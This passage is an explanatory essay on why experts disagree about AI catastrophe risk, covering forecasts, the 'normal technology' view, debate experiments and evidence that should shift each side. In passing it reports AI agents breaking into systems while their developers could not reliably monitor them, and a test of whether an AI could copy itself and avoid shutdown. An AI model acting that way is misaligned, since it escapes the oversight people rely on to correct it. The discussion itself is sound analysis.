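Disagreement about speed alone can therefore triple someone's estimate. It cannot explain Kokotajlo's 80 percent, because by these figures even someone certain of rapid progress would put the chance at only 10 percent. The forecasts also differ on timing. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050, while Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

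Part of this disagreement may again come from what people mean by "rapid". Hubinger and Kokotajlo worry about systems far more capable than the best humans, so they may expect much faster progress than the panel's scenario includes, and may agree with the panel about the effects of less rapid progress.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main academic case against expecting sudden, drastic consequences from AI. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but over decades.

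Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations then rearrange themselves to get the full benefit. Progress in the first step can be very fast without speeding up the last. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

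This argument also applies to loss of control. Stories in which a machine ruthlessly pursues a badly chosen goal usually assume that someone has put it in charge of something important. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an organisation would first want to see it work reliably on lesser tasks, where a tendency to misread instructions would show up. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They think ordinary controls, such as limits on what a model can access, and institutions that can recover from accidents matter more for safety than the model's values. They also worry that restricting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power.

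Evidence from inside Anthropic supports both sides. Staff outside technical roles used AI for coding about twice a month each in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026, according to Zhou. That is much faster adoption than a 40-year delay would imply. But Anthropic's agents spent 80 percent of their time waiting for a human to reply, and Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If people limit how fast AI is put to use at a company whose business is AI, they will probably slow it for longer in a hospital or a court.

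The break-ins of 2026 count against the claim that organisations will wait for proof of reliability, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both running agents that they could not yet reliably monitor. Competition may lead other organisations to hand over control just as early. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the damage was small and that Anthropic then switched off internet access for its internal evaluations, which is the kind of ordinary control they mean.

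*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland and two others, is the best-known statement of the opposite view. In it, AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within months. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the scenario's authors published a list of their shared beliefs in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon.

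Much of their dispute is therefore about speed rather than consequences. Both sides think a machine that could replace nearly everyone at once would be extraordinary, but they disagree about whether one is likely to appear in the next few years and how much can be learned about that from a strong test result. Both expected AI to master most existing tests soon, so a new record is weak evidence for either side.

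The two sides' recommendations overlap much more than their forecasts do. Both consider alignment unsolved and think AI should not yet control critical systems. Both support transparency, audits and governments that can follow what the companies are doing, and both think governments should watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside one company. Legislators could act on these shared recommendations without first deciding whose forecast for 2027 is right.

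### What happens when people argue

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether argument could close a much wider gap. They brought together 22 people, some concerned about the danger and some sceptical of it. The concerned group were experts on AI or its risks, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

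The participants discussed one another's reasons at length, but neither side moved much. They differed more about the long run and how readily the world changes than about the next few years, where their expectations were too close to explain the gap in concern. Misunderstanding did not fully explain it either. Sceptics put more weight on how rarely anything has come close to wiping out humanity. The two groups were much closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, within a thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent.

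Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. They wanted cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

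Cruxes often disappoint like this because of how probability works. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks evaluators have a 60 percent chance of finding the dangerous ability by 2030. If finding it would raise her estimate to 24 percent, then not finding it must lower the estimate to 14 percent, because

(0.6 × 24) + (0.4 × 14) = 20

Anyone who would worry more if testers found a dangerous ability in an AI model must worry at least a little less when careful testers look for one and don't find it. People who already expect testers to find the ability will worry only slightly more when they do, and people who think the ability has little to do with extinction won't change their views much either way.

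This took place in 2023, before AI agents had broken into any computer systems, and the two sides were not developers and academics. It still suggests that a discussion between an OpenAI researcher and a sceptical professor would achieve less than one might hope.

People new to the debate are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a March 2026 event at Harvard where Nate Soares argued to about 180 people that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned and challenged him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

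Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 gave a higher chance of catastrophe afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, although the median answer moved up a 20-point range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
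| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The self-described experts were the only group in which nobody became more worried, but the group was small, and the 20 percent who became less worried were two people. This fits the 2023 experiment, in which people who already knew the subject barely changed their views. An academic who has never studied the arguments may be much more open to them than one who has read them and disagreed.

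The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. People answered the second survey just after hearing him, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. They may also have felt pressure to agree, although their answers were anonymous. The 25 students, academics and university staff did not differ significantly from the other 64 people in their estimates before the event or in how much they changed them, but the group is too small and unusual to be much evidence about universities.

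### Forecasts that have changed

Evidence so far mostly supports those who expected fast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. Experts had also underestimated progress on three earlier tests.

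One reader pointed out that the score was based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. The improvement was therefore smaller than it looked, but it still brought a forecast for 2030 forward by about five years.

Experts may have started to revise their expectations. In February 2026, the panel's members gave rapid progress a higher chance than the people Karger and colleagues had surveyed over the previous months, but their economic forecasts were hardly different. If this reflects a change of mind, experts now expect faster progress without expecting a much larger economic effect. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison cannot show that any individual changed their view.

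The clearest public change of position was Amodei's. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* took the dangers seriously but criticised some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for what he saw as calls for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. His essay that month named the evidence that had changed his mind, which makes the change easier to judge than a general statement of alarm.

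Employees also appear to have become more concerned. In November, Parekh relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release. Some were debating whether to train new ones. "Many" is imprecise, and sources willing to talk to a reporter may not be representative. But these employees had apparently changed their minds about particular models they could use, not just about AI in general.

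### Observations that should move each side

A test is useful only if people agree on it beforehand, because they can explain away almost any event later. Even a precise question can exclude a closely related event. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models were already on sale.

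The table lists observations that ought to change someone's mind, and how far each had happened by late 2026.

| Observation | Who should update | Which way | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find dangerous behaviour and others reproduce it | Academics who distrust company reports | More worried about loss of control | Partly. The UK AI Security Institute found it in Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's assessment includes reruns |
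| AI research speeds up because AI does more of it | People who expect slow progress | Towards faster progress | Partly. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about double, but much of the evidence is secret |
| Progress on new, harder tests stalls for several years | Frontier staff | Towards slower progress | No |
| Safety methods keep working on more capable models, and outsiders confirm it | People who fear loss of control | Less worried | No. OpenAI reports that its main check is weakening |
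| Years of wide use of AI agents pass without serious harm | People who fear catastrophe | Less worried | Too early to judge |
| AI clearly raises growth across a whole economy | Economists, and Narayanan and Kapoor | Towards larger and faster effects | Not by March, when Karger and colleagues called the evidence mixed |
| A company gives up a lot of revenue for safety | Critics who see warnings as advertising | More willing to believe the company is sincere | Partly. Anthropic delayed a training run, at an unknown cost |

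People who expected slow progress should revise their views the most. Several of their forecasts have already proved wrong, and METR's estimate gives them another reason to expect faster progress. They can expect faster progress without expecting extinction. By the panel's figures, someone who moved from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress should raise their estimate of the probability of a mass-casualty catastrophe by 8 percentage points.

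People who think AI models behave badly only because tests are poorly set up should also be slightly less sure of this, given how Mythos 5 behaved in the reruns. The evidence would be much harder to dismiss if academics who doubted the first result designed a test and found the same behaviour in a different developer's model.

Quiet years should reassure people who fear catastrophe, but only slowly. The panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event does happen, experts thought it had a one in four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Combining these medians gives a rough idea of how the estimate should fall:

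| If no such event has happened by | Chance that one happens by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Today | 62% |
| 2031 | 55% |
| 2035 | 45% |

Nine years without a disaster would therefore leave the typical expert close to even odds. Someone who fears a sudden takeover by a much more capable system could change their estimate even less, since they would expect a peaceful decade with weaker systems anyway. This makes their view hard to test, which is a fair criticism but does not make it wrong. They could respond by naming in advance the abilities that should cause smaller accidents before any takeover, and lowering their estimate if those abilities spread without harm.

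When a company makes a large sacrifice, critics learn about its motives but very little about how dangerous AI is. Someone who agrees with Soares that Anthropic does not live up to its leaders' stated beliefs could trust those leaders less and still be just as afraid of AI.

Sacher and colleagues asked frontier staff about 2030, which is soon enough for the same employees to check their answers. If AI has made no Nobel-level discovery by then and American economic growth is still near 2.5 percent, most of Anthropic's staff will have overestimated either the technology or how quickly the world can use it. If AI has made such discoveries and growth has barely risen, they will have been right about how fast AI advances, and Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about how slowly the rest of the economy follows.
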